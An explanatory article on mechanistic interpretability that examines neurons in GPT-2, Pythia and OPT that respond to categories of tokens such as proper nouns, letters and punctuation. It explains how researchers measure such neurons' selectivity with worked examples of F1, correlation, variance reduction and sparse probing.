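# Neurons in language models that respond to categories of tokens, such as proper nouns

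## What does it mean for a neuron to respond to a category of tokens?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each contain many simple units called neurons. Some neurons produce high values on one kind of word or symbol and stay close to zero on everything else. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) reported single neurons for plurals, negation, verb forms and individual letters in models of the 2019 GPT-2 design. If such neurons are what they appear to be, a researcher can tell part of what a model is computing from one neuron's value. But saying that a neuron "responds to a category" can mean several different things, and good evidence for one claim can be poor evidence for another.

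### Tokens and tags

A transformer works on tokens, the entries of a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark, and it usually includes the space before it. Small differences in spelling therefore change what the model receives. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* that in the Pythia models, from the research group EleutherAI, "Harvard" is one token after a space but splits into "Har" and "vard" without the space. The word "on" can have four tokens, with or without the space and with or without the capital. Some GPT-2 neurons that respond to particular words fire differently on these variants.

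Some token categories, such as "contains a digit" and "all capitals", depend only on the token's characters, so the vocabulary can be sorted without looking at any sentences. Grammatical categories also depend on the sentence. "Rose" is a proper noun in "Rose left early" and a common noun in "Rose petals covered the floor", although the token is the same. A part-of-speech tag records that difference. The 2023 Pythia study uses 16 such tags, including NOUN, VERB, PUNC and PROPN (proper noun), and separate labels for features such as plural number and past tense. The GPT-2 study took its labels from spaCy, a software package that tags text automatically, so it counts tagging mistakes as mistakes by the neuron.

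Part-of-speech tags belong to words, but models process tokens, so the tags have to be mapped to tokens. For Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues matched an annotated corpus to the model's tokens character by character. (Their text names the corpus as the Penn Treebank, but their table of datasets lists EWT, the usual abbreviation for the English Web Treebank.) Such a mapping would naturally give each token the tag of the word it came from, so if "Harvard" were split into "Har" and "vard", both would be tagged as proper nouns. A neuron that fired only on the last token of each name would miss "Har", and its score as a proper-noun neuron would drop for a reason that has little to do with grammar. This is a realistic concern, since the same study cites work on factual recall in which MLP neurons mattered most at the last token of a multi-token subject.

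### One token's path through an MLP block

A model reading "The senator met Maria Lopez in Boston." first replaces each token (here assumed to be one word) with a vector, its embedding. Each position then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every block in every layer adds to. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the sequence. An attention block brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), processes each position by itself. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities.

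By the middle layers, the vector at "Lopez" can hold information about "Maria", "met" and "Lopez", but not about "in", which comes later. A neuron can track a part of speech only because the vector can hold this earlier context. In Pythia, however, the attention and MLP blocks of a layer run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token and its neurons cannot tell the two uses of "Rose" apart.

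In GPT-2 the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

where x is the (normalized) vector at one position, the W's are learned matrices and the b's learned offsets, or biases. The function σ acts on each number separately. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero; GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. The middle of the computation is wide. In the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model x has 4,096 entries, and each of the 32 layers has 16,384 neurons, 524,288 in all.

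A single neuron is one row of W_in, its bias, and the matching column of W_out. Its activation is

a = σ(w_in · x + b)

and the block's output is the sum, over all neurons, of a times w_out, plus the final bias. The input weights decide when the neuron fires, and the output weights decide what it adds to the residual stream when it does. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, work through a toy case with the inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A neuron with input weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 gets 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606, an activation of about 0.67. Another, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets about −3.02, which ReLU cuts to zero, and so contributes nothing at that position.

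Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for values that come directly after an elementwise nonlinearity like σ, and call all other coordinates "units" or "dimensions". The distinction matters when comparing results, because other authors use "neuron" for any coordinate of any vector in the network.

### Gated MLPs

Many newer models have a different block. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the single input matrix with two and multiplied their results together. In the SwiGLU version, without biases, the block is

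MLP(x) = W_down (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry and Swish is another smooth relative of ReLU. The names gate, up and down projection for the three matrices follow *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). With size and computation held equal, the change lowered the log-perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of Shazeer's test model from 1.677 with ReLU to 1.636. He had no explanation for the gain. The design spread anyway, and *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it.

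A gated neuron has two vectors of input weights and one of output weights, so its "activation" at each position could mean the gate value, the linear value from W_up, or their product. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of protein language models, uses the product. This is the sensible counterpart of the older definition, because the product multiplies the output weights. A gate that opens on every noun is only weak evidence that the neuron responds to nouns, because the linear value may be near zero for most of them.

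Unlike a GELU neuron's activation, the product can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, depending on the sign of the linear part when the gate is open (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025, *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*). The same neuron can therefore add its output vector on some tokens and subtract it on others. Which direction counts as positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both the linear input weights and the output weights leaves the block's output unchanged. For a gated neuron, "fires" therefore has to mean "moves far from its resting value in either direction", and a list of its highest activations may show only half of what it does. Gerstner and Schütze also found many neurons whose gate and linear weights are nearly orthogonal but seem to represent the same concept, a pattern they call double checking. Both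 studies by Gurnee and colleagues used ungated models, so someone would have to check both signs before applying their results to Llama-type models.

### Firing on a category, before it, or in its favour

Return to the senator. A neuron might fire at "Maria", "Lopez" and "Boston", in which case it fires *on* proper nouns. It might fire at "met" and "in", where a name comes next; it then fires *before* proper nouns. Or its output weights might raise the scores of names, so that it makes proper nouns *more likely* as the next token. The first two claims are about activations and differ only in whether the label comes from the current token or the following one. The third is about weights. Multiplying the unembedding matrix by a neuron's output weights gives an approximate figure for how much the neuron pushes each vocabulary token up or down, ignoring whatever later layers do with its output.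 (In a gated MLP a negative activation reverses the push.)

The third claim does not follow from the second, because a neuron can fire before years and still make them less likely. In GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues found prediction neurons, which raise the probability of a coherent set of tokens such as the integers from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons, which lower the probability of such a set. The suppression neurons fired far more often when the next token belonged to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but uncertain.

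A neuron can fire on one category of tokens and promote another. Some Pythia neurons fire on the punctuation that ends a sentence, and Gurnee and colleagues found that these neurons promote most capitalized tokens and suppress most lowercase ones, as one would expect at the start of a new sentence. Among the capitalized tokens, words like "Finally" and "However" were promoted most, while proper nouns were among the most suppressed. Someone who looked only at the output weights might think these neurons were about names and connectives, even though they fire on sentence-ending punctuation.

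Firing on a token and firing just before it are harder to tell apart for names than for years, because names come in runs. In "met Maria Lopez", "Maria" is a proper noun and so is the next token, so a neuron that fires on names and one that fires before names will often both fire there. Names that split into several tokens add to the overlap. The two neurons can be distinguished at the edges of the run, on "met", where only the next token is a name, and on "Lopez", where only the current one is.

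### Selectivity and preference

A neuron can be more likely to fire on tokens in a category without being selective for that category. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 tokens are proper nouns, and that a neuron fires on 80% of them and on 10% of all other tokens. It is eight times as likely to fire on a proper noun as on another token. Yet it fires 40 times on proper nouns and 95 times on other tokens, so about 70% of its firing is outside the category. Gurnee and colleagues set a stricter standard when they look for neurons that fire "if (and ideally only if)" the feature is present. The "if" part is recall, the share of tokens in the category that the neuron fires on, and the "only if" part is precision, the share of its firing that is on tokens in the category. The usual formulas for selectivity weigh recall and precision differently.

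Precision depends heavily on which other tokens the researcher compares the category against. One Pythia neuron distinguished the titles of scientific papers from other tokens in a test set with a combined score for precision and recall above 0.95 out of 1. But fewer than half of its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which are too rare in a random sample of text to affect the score much.

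### Why a single neuron might mean something, and why it might not

A network can represent a category such as "proper noun" as a direction, meaning a particular mixture of many neurons' activations, rather than in a single neuron. The main reason to look at neurons one at a time is that the function σ acts on each one separately. Without σ, the MLP block would compute only W_out W_in x. One could then rotate the middle layer by any rotation matrix and undo the rotation in W_out. This would change every "neuron" but leave the output identical, so the individual coordinates would carry no special meaning. With σ, the rotation no longer cancels, and the neurons become a special set of directions, called a privileged basis. The entry-by-entry product in a gated MLP has the same effect.

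By this argument, the coordinates of the residual stream, which have no such function, should be arbitrary. In practice they stand out somewhat, as *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) confirmed. The paper tentatively attributed this to Adam, the algorithm that adjusts the weights in training. The theory is therefore only a guide to where meaningful coordinates are likely. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) also stresses that a privileged basis does not guarantee that features line up with neurons, and that clean neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

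Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they fire on several unrelated things. One neuron in the smallest Pythia model fires on "factors" in "prime factors" and also on a fragment of the phrase "International Coven". According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, Geva and colleagues found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model in 2020. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons "faceted" rather than polysemantic, since its triggers share a meaning, but they concede that this boundary is subjective. One could likewise describe a neuron that fired on the names of people, cities and companies as a single proper-noun neuron or as three detectors in one.

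The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. A construction in the 2023 Pythia study shows how this can work without loss. It assumes that exactly one of n features is present at a time, just as exactly one token occupies each position. The features are placed at equal angles around a circle of radius α, so they share two dimensions. The test for a feature takes the dot product of the current vector with that feature's vector, adds a negative bias b, and applies ReLU. The dot product is α² for the right feature and α² cos(2π/n) for its nearest neighbours. Setting b = −α² cos(2π/n) brings the neighbours to exactly zero, and choosing α so that α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 makes the output for the right feature 1. For five features, α² is about 1.45 and b about −0.45. Each of the two coordinates is polysemantic when inspected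 alone, but all five features can be recovered exactly.

The construction describes compression in the residual stream, and superposition among MLP neurons is less well understood. But Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements on their own. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but stored more than two, with some interference between them, when the features were sparse (each usually absent).

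Individual names are natural candidates for superposition because there are many of them, each is rare, and two seldom occur at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues guess that GPT-3 has information on more people than its roughly 5 million neurons. The category "proper noun", however, is a single, very common feature, and in toy models the most important features tend to have dedicated neurons, so a proper-noun neuron is consistent with the theory, although the theory doesn't predict one.

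Recent work suggests that single neurons are more useful than the superposition argument alone would imply. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break activations into cleaner parts. About a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. This is evidence that a small set of neurons can perform a grammatical computation, but it leaves open whether any one of them is selective, since a neuron can matter for agreement and still fire on many other things.

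## How do researchers measure a neuron's selectivity?

A researcher can start from a neuron and look for a label that fits it, or start from a labelled category and look for neurons that track it. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, call these "concept search" and "neuron search". In one early concept search they describe, researchers collected the 20 short contexts on which each neuron was most active and worked out by hand what they had in common. For GPT-2, Gurnee and colleagues automated much of this step by writing several hundred tests that mark every token yes or no (for example, "contains a digit") and scoring neurons against each test. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues instead started from more than 100 labelled features and looked for the neurons that best predicted each one.

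A neuron search returns the best neuron for proper nouns even if no neuron is very selective for them, and a concept search returns the best label on its list even if the neuron's real trigger is not on it. The size of the score therefore matters as well as the ranking, and it depends heavily on the scoring method and the text used.

### Scoring one neuron against one category

Suppose a text of 100,000 tokens contains 6,000 proper nouns, and a neuron either fires (1) or does not fire (0) on each token. It fires on 4,000 tokens, 3,000 of them proper nouns. It therefore does not fire on the other 3,000 proper nouns. Of the 94,000 tokens that are not proper nouns, it fires on 1,000 and does not fire on 93,000.

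The simplest score is the difference of class means, the neuron's average activation on the category minus its average on everything else. Here that is 3,000/6,000 − 1,000/94,000, or about 0.49. The score needs no training and takes a fraction of a second to compute, but it depends on the neuron's scale, so a neuron with the same pattern and activations ten times as large would score 4.9. Sajjad and colleagues note that the spread of activations differs strikingly between layers, and they cite a proposal to rescale every neuron to the same mean and spread first. In the Pythia study, Gurnee and colleagues describe the score as an absolute difference in their main text, but the formula in their appendix has no absolute value. Without the absolute value, a gated neuron that goes strongly negative on names would rank last.

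Correlation removes the scale. If v is the neuron's activation and y is 1 on proper nouns and 0 elsewhere, the Pearson correlation is

ρ = E[(v − μ_v)(y − μ_y)] / (σ_v σ_y)

where the μ's are means and the σ's standard deviations. The invented neuron gets 0.59. Correlation also works without any labels, if y is the activation of another neuron. This was its main use in the GPT-2 study. Gurnee and colleagues took each neuron in one model and found its best match in each of four others trained from different random starting points, using 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best match available after randomly mixing the neurons of a layer. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an average excess above 0.5, and the catalogue of neuron types in the study comes from such neurons. A neuron that was perfectly selective for names in only one of the five models would be missing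 from it.

Precision and recall treat the neuron as a yes-or-no classifier, so for a real neuron the researcher has to choose a threshold above which it counts as firing. F1 combines the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented neuron has a precision of 3,000/4,000 = 0.75, a recall of 3,000/6,000 = 0.5 and an F1 of 0.6. F1 suits rare categories better than accuracy does because it ignores the 93,000 tokens on which the neuron correctly does not fire. Those tokens raise this neuron's accuracy to 96%, only two points above the 94% for a neuron that never fires.

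According to Gurnee and colleagues, high recall with low precision suggests that the neuron tracks something broader than the label, or that it is polysemantic. High precision with low recall suggests that it tracks something narrower, as when the best match for the label "French" is a neuron for French nouns. The invented neuron might be a place-name neuron with an unrelated second trigger, but precision and recall alone aren't enough to confirm that.

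The survey by Sajjad and colleagues includes two related scores. Intersection over union divides the number of correct firings by the number of tokens that are in the category, make the neuron fire, or both. For the invented neuron, this is 3,000/7,000, or 0.43. Intersection over union always ranks neurons in the same order as F1. Average precision uses the activation values as prediction scores and combines the results over all thresholds, so researchers don't have to choose one.

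The GPT-2 study scored its labels by variance reduction:

1 − [(1 − β) σ²(v | y = 0) + β σ²(v | y = 1)] / σ²(v)

Here β is the share of tokens in the category and σ² is variance. The formula compares the neuron's total variance with the weighted average of its variance within two groups, proper nouns and all other tokens. The invented neuron is on for 4% of tokens, so its total variance is 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384. Its variance is 0.25 within the proper nouns and about 0.0105 within the other tokens. The weighted average is 0.06 × 0.25 + 0.94 × 0.0105, or about 0.0249, so the reduction in variance is 1 − 0.0249/0.0384, or about 0.35.

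For a yes-or-no label, variance reduction is the square of the correlation (0.59² is about 0.35), so it ranks neurons by the strength of their correlation and ignores the sign. It can still differ sharply from F1. For example, a neuron might be 0 on every token outside the category, 1 on half the tokens inside it, and 5 on the other half. With a threshold of 0.5, its precision and recall are perfect, but its variance reduction is only about 0.68 because the label does not account for the fivefold difference in activation among names. F1 is the better measure if the claim is that the neuron detects names, but the unexplained third of the variance matters if the claim is that "proper noun" describes everything the neuron does.

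### The same neuron on a different sample

Researchers often build a test set with a higher share of the category than ordinary text contains, because a probe learns little from a few examples. This changes the same neuron's scores. In a sample with 6,000 proper nouns and 6,000 other tokens, the invented neuron still fires on 3,000 of the proper nouns but on only about 64 of the others, so its precision rises from 0.75 to about 0.98.

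If r is the share of category tokens on which a neuron fires, f the share of other tokens on which it fires, and π the category's share of the sample, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Recall is r, so it stays at 0.5. The difference of class means, which is r − f for an on-off neuron, doesn't change either. The table compares the invented neuron (called "narrow") with a broad one that fires on 80% of proper nouns and 10% of everything else, like the neuron in the earlier example of preference without selectivity. The last row gives the F1 of a rule that labels every token a proper noun.

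| | Proper nouns are 6% of sample | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow neuron, precision | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Narrow neuron, F1 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Narrow neuron, variance reduction | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Broad neuron, precision | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Broad neuron, F1 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| Broad neuron, variance reduction | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Always "yes", F1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

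On ordinary text, the narrow neuron scores better than the broad one on both F1 and variance reduction, but it scores worse on both when proper nouns make up 20% or 50% of the sample. On the balanced sample, its F1 is slightly lower than that of a rule that labels every token a proper noun, although 98% of the neuron's firing is on proper nouns.

This makes it hard to compare figures from different papers. The Pythia study reports an average positive share of 20% for its part-of-speech data. Sixteen mutually exclusive tags would average about 6% each in running text, so the sample evidently contained extra positives. The GPT-2 study, however, computed variance reduction over all tokens in its input. An F1 of 0.7 in the Pythia study and a variance reduction of 0.4 in the GPT-2 study could therefore describe similar neurons or very different ones. Papers could avoid most of this difficulty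 by reporting r and f, which let readers calculate the precision at any frequency.

### What the negatives are

The choice of negative examples matters as much as their number. Gurnee and colleagues illustrate this with a search for a politician neuron. If the data consist only of people's names, some of them politicians, researchers can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for political content in general, which would also fire on "The Democratic Party". They can't distinguish a politician neuron from a person neuron if the negatives are random tokens, because few of those are names of people who aren't politicians. Good negatives separate the category from similar ones, so researchers need some idea beforehand of which similar categories the neuron might respond to.

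A neuron that seems to respond to English proper nouns may only be responding to capital letters. A neuron that fires on every capitalized word would look fairly selective for proper nouns if researchers compared them with random tokens, most of which are lowercase. It would not look selective if they compared proper nouns with capitalized words that are not names, such as "However" at the start of a sentence, because it would fire on both.

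The Pythia study used different kinds of negatives for different linguistic features. For part-of-speech tags, any token outside the category could be a negative. For features that only some words have, such as verb tense, the negatives came from the same word class. The score of a past-tense neuron therefore reflects only how well it separates past-tense verbs from other verbs, and firing on other tokens, such as commas, does not lower it.

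### One-neuron and k-sparse probes

A probe that reads a single neuron is a logistic regression with one input. It estimates the probability that a token belongs to the category as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(wa + c))

where a is the activation and w and c are learned numbers. The probe answers yes when wa + c is above zero, which for positive w means when a is above −c/w. Training it therefore amounts to choosing a threshold, along with a direction, since a negative w means that the neuron is low on the category. Because Gurnee and colleagues trained with balanced class weights, an error on a rare positive cost the probe more than an error on a common negative. They note that a higher weight on the positives favours recall over precision.

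A k-sparse probe uses at most k neurons. Choosing them is hard because a layer of the largest Pythia model in the study has 16,384 neurons, which make about 134 million possible pairs. The researchers first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons whose mean activation differed most between classes, then compared several shortcuts for choosing among them. Some score each neuron separately, for example by that same difference or by mutual information, a measure of how much the activation reveals about the label. Another trains a probe on all the remaining neurons, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and keeps the neurons with the largest weights. The researchers also introduced adaptive thresholding, which trains a probe on many neurons, drops those with the smallest weights, retrains on the rest and repeats. For every method, they then fitted a new logistic regression to the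 chosen neurons and measured F1 on text held out from training.

The simple methods did about as well as the expensive ones:

| Selection method | F1, one neuron | F1, eight neurons | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of a penalized probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

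These scores are averages over models and features, using the best layer each time. They are somewhat inflated because the best layer was chosen by its score on the test data. A random neuron scored 0.573, so an F1 of 0.6 is weak evidence that a neuron is selective, although the random neurons were probably drawn from those that had already passed the filter and so were better than typical.

If a sparse probe identifies a category much better with eight neurons than with one, superposition is one possible reason. The category may also be a union of narrower ones, as when separate neurons respond to different kinds of athlete and none responds to all of them. Or it may be an intersection, such as Gurnee and colleagues' example of living female soccer players, which a model could represent with neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A sparse probe can also miss duplicate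 neurons. If two neurons carry the same information, the probe needs only one, so the researcher has to remove that neuron and search again to find the other.

### Ranking neurons by the weights of a probe

An older method trains a probe on all neurons at once and treats the size of each weight as a measure of importance. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, applied it to translation and language models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that predates transformers. Their "neurons" are coordinates of the LSTM's state. They ran about 20,000 sentences through each model, recorded the state at every word and trained a logistic regression to predict the word's tag. The quantity it minimizes is

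prediction error + λ₁ Σ|θ| + λ₂ Σθ²

where the θ's are the weights. The λ₁ penalty drives most weights to zero and so favours a few specialized units. The λ₂ penalty spreads weight over groups of units that vary together. The combination, known as elastic net, is a compromise, and the ranking depends on where one strikes it. Dalvi and colleagues set both λ's to 0.00001, which lowered accuracy on English part-of-speech tags only from 94.0% to 93.4%. With λ₁ at 0.001 it would have fallen to about 83%.

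For each tag, they then sorted the units by absolute weight and kept the top ones that together held a given share of the total absolute weight, such as 25%. To rank units across all tags, they raised this share step by step from a very small value, adding new units to the list as they appeared.

They checked the ranking by silencing units in the probe's input. With English tags and the translation model, the probe labeled 93.5% of words correctly with all units, 69.8% with only the top tenth, and 15.8% with only the bottom tenth. But when they retrained the probe on each tenth, it reached 89.1% with the top tenth and 80.6% with the bottom. The ranking identified the units the original probe relied on, but it was a much weaker guide to where the information was, since even the lowest-ranked units held most of what a new probe needed.

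Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to transformers and automated the choice of the λ's. Their rule favors settings that leave a wide gap between top and bottom units, and penalizes those that lower the probe's accuracy. In BERT, 400 of 9,984 coordinates were enough for 95.9% accuracy on part-of-speech tags, against 96.0% with all of them. They also report a "selectivity" for each probe, which is its accuracy minus that of a second probe trained to predict a random label assigned to each word type. A low value means that the probe could have succeeded by memorizing words. Restricting the BERT probe to the 400 coordinates raised the value from 14 to 32 points. Unlike selectivity as used in this section, this value describes a probe on a particular task and does not measure how exclusively any one neuron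 fires on nouns.

A neuron can have a large probe weight without being selective. Suppose one neuron fires on every capitalized word, and a second fires only on capitalized words that are not names. Subtracting the second neuron's activation from the first's leaves only the names, so a probe for proper nouns would give the two neurons weights of equal size and opposite sign. Ranked by weight size, the second neuron would be near the top for proper nouns even though it never fires on one. Probe weights are useful for finding a group of neurons that predicts a category together, but a claim about a single neuron needs that neuron's own precision and recall.

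### When a good probe hides a bad ranking

In the studies by Dalvi and Durrani and their colleagues, the probe that produced the ranking also served to test it. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that the result then depends on the strength of the probe as well as the quality of the ranking. They separated the two by testing each ranking with both the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues and a Gaussian probe from other work, which assumes that each coordinate follows a bell curve. They also ranked neurons without a probe, by the difference of class means. They tested each ranking in its original order and in reverse, and included a random ranking.

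The experiments covered grammatical attributes such as number, gender and tense in nine languages, at three layers of multilingual BERT, for 156 combinations in all. The "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of a layer's output, not units inside the MLP. In nearly half of the combinations, every proper ranking beat the random one and the random one beat every reversed one, as hoped. In the rest, one probe did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other probe did with its own best ranking, so judging the rankings by accuracy alone would have favored a list of neurons in the wrong order.

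Memorization is part of the explanation. The Gaussian probe was often more accurate, but its accuracy on random word labels was also closer to its accuracy on the real task. In most of the part-of-speech cases, the Gaussian probe won with bad rankings. Antverg and Belinkov point out that tags such as "pronoun" and "determiner" cover short, closed lists of words, so a probe can do well largely by memorizing the words.

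They also argue that a neuron can hold information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, they changed the top-ranked coordinates mid-computation and checked which word the model predicted. Setting coordinates to zero had little effect. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2 without changing the output. They had more success with what they call translation, which moves a word's vector from the average for one value (say, masculine) towards the average for another (feminine). When this succeeds, the predicted word changes form but remains the same word, as when "makes" becomes "made". For Spanish gender in layer 2, translating the 50 coordinates ranked highest by difference of means changed the form this way in 37% of predictions, while setting the same 50 to zero never did.

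The rankings that did well with probes did not do well here. The Gaussian ranking had been the best with probes for small sets of neurons, but for English tense in layer 2, it needed 150 coordinates to change the tense in 26% of predictions. The difference of means reached 38% with 30 coordinates, and the linear probe's ranking reached 39% with 60. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses overlap but are not the same.

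The comparison somewhat favours the difference of means. Translation moves each coordinate in proportion to the difference between the class averages, so ranking by this difference selects the coordinates that the intervention moves furthest. The shifts were also large, up to eight times the difference between the averages, and may have taken the model into states it never reaches on real text. Even so, the gap between the probe and intervention results is good evidence that probe accuracy is a poor guide to which neurons the model uses.

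### The reply from optimal sparse probing

Gurnee and colleagues offer optimal sparse probing as a way to separate the effects of the probe from those of the neuron ranking. It chooses the neurons and fits the classifier as a single problem. The algorithm tightens its estimate of the lowest possible training error until it can prove that no other set of k neurons would give a lower error. If the proof succeeds, a poor ranking can't explain a low score. The probe also has little capacity to memorize words because it has so few inputs.

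In practice, the guarantee covers only 50 neurons in each layer, because the researchers saved time by giving the algorithm only those with the largest difference of class means. That difference depends on scale, so a perfectly selective neuron with small activations could be left out. The researchers also stopped each run after 60 seconds, and runs often reached that limit at larger k. The algorithm optimizes a particular training loss and penalty, not F1 on new text, which explains how it could score 0.831 with one neuron when the plain difference of means scored 0.832. For single neurons, researchers can easily avoid the problem by testing every neuron in the layer.

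Even an optimal probe doesn't answer the other objection, that a model may not use what a neuron encodes. Gurnee and colleagues accept that probing "offers limited insight into causation". They found single neurons that tracked a person's gender, the person's occupation, or whether the person was alive, but switching such neurons off while the model answered questions about those facts had very little effect. They suggest that the model had already worked out the fact before those neurons fired, or that other neurons did the same job.

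## Which neurons respond to particular words, letters, punctuation and numbers?

Categories are easiest to check when a researcher can identify them from a token's spelling or its immediate neighbours. Some of the first interpretable units found in language models responded to categories of this kind. In 2015, Karpathy and colleagues found cells in recurrent networks that tracked line length, brackets and quotation marks. Researchers later found bracket and quotation units in recurrent translation models too, according to the review of earlier work in *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023). A cell that tracks a quotation has to stay active from the opening mark to the closing one, so its category is a stretch of text, whereas many transformer neurons respond to a single word.

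### Token detectors

Voita and colleagues searched Meta's OPT models, released in 2022 with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so they could count any activation above zero as firing. They recorded activations on more than 5 million tokens of encyclopedia text, online discussion, mathematics and code. They counted a neuron as a token detector if at least 95% of its firing was on a set of one to five tokens and it fired on at least 95% of the occurrences of each. Its precision and recall are therefore both at least 0.95, on text that was not enriched with examples of those tokens. They excluded the beginning-of-text token because many neurons fire mostly on it.

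The largest model had 5,351 token detectors. They are a small minority of its neurons, since each layer has more than 35,000, but together they respond to over 10,000 tokens. Most detectors respond to several spellings of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital or a leading space. Some also respond to related forms, such as one that fires on "he", "him" and "himself".

The definition sets strict percentage thresholds but no minimum number of firings. A neuron that fired once, on a token that appeared once, would qualify. This could inflate the count, because many neurons in these models hardly ever fire. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% never fired on a larger sample of over 20 million tokens. The published examples respond to several variants of common words, so they are unlikely to be flukes of this kind, but the total of 5,351 may include some.

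Voita and colleagues concentrated on the lower half of each model, where neurons fire most rarely. In the smaller models the number of detectors per layer rises and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more have many from the first layer. No layer of the largest model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, and each layer mostly covers tokens that the layers below it do not. The researchers suggest that early layers handle simple patterns, which are few enough for some to have a dedicated neuron, while later layers handle finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for this. The 350-million-parameter model is an exception. It applies normalization after each block instead of before, and its neurons do not have the same narrow sets of triggers. The number of token detectors therefore seems to depend on details of the architecture as well as on size.

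The researchers applied the same test to sequences of three tokens, allowing up to 50 trigrams per neuron. Larger models again had more detectors, and the number of trigrams covered jumped at 30 billion parameters. Some of these trigram detectors may just be token detectors, since a neuron that detects a rare token also fires on every trigram that ends in it.

### What token detectors write

To see what the detectors add to the residual stream, Voita and colleagues projected their output weights onto the vocabulary. As they expected, the detectors promote plausible next tokens. But the detectors also tend to suppress the tokens that trigger them, as in these examples from the largest model (leaving out variants in spacing and capitals):

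| Layer | Fires on | Promotes most | Suppresses most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | title, titles | holder, holders, shot, sponsor | title, titles |
| 5 | weather | patterns, conditions | weather |
| 10 | school, schools, schooling | girl, boy, house, district | school, schools |

More than 80% of the detectors suppress the tokens that trigger them, whereas about half would do so if their output weights were unrelated to those tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that the model actively removes the current token's identity as it turns that token's representation into a prediction of the next token. Earlier work had assumed that later additions only obscured this information.

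The evidence for removal comes from the weights. The researchers did not switch the detectors off and check whether later layers then held more information about the current token. The projection also leaves out the later layers, which is a large omission for a neuron in layer 1.

### Letters and previous tokens

Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 neurons that recur in separately trained models and found that the most common type was the unigram neuron, which fires on one particular word or piece of a word. These neurons are mostly in the first two layers, and many have near duplicates that respond to the same string. Some of the duplicates for "an" treated it the same as a whole word, at the start of a longer word ("anagram") and inside one ("gigantism"), while others distinguished between these cases.

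Alphabet neurons are unigram neurons that fire most strongly on the token for a single letter and more weakly on tokens that begin with that letter. Gurnee and colleagues found them for 18 of the 26 English letters, and some letters had several near-duplicate neurons. The other eight letters may also have such neurons, since the count includes only neurons that passed the test for recurring across models.

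A language model receives text as token IDs, and the ID for "school" doesn't indicate that the word begins with "s". A neuron that fires on words beginning with "s" therefore reflects information about spelling that the model had to learn from how tokens are used.

The comma neuron that Gurnee and colleagues illustrate fires on whatever token follows a comma, rather than on the comma itself. An attention block must first have copied information about the comma to that position. After finding this neuron, the researchers reran their unigram tests with every label shifted one position later and found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6. The Pythia neurons described earlier that fire on the ends of sentences are a better example of neurons that respond to punctuation at the current position.

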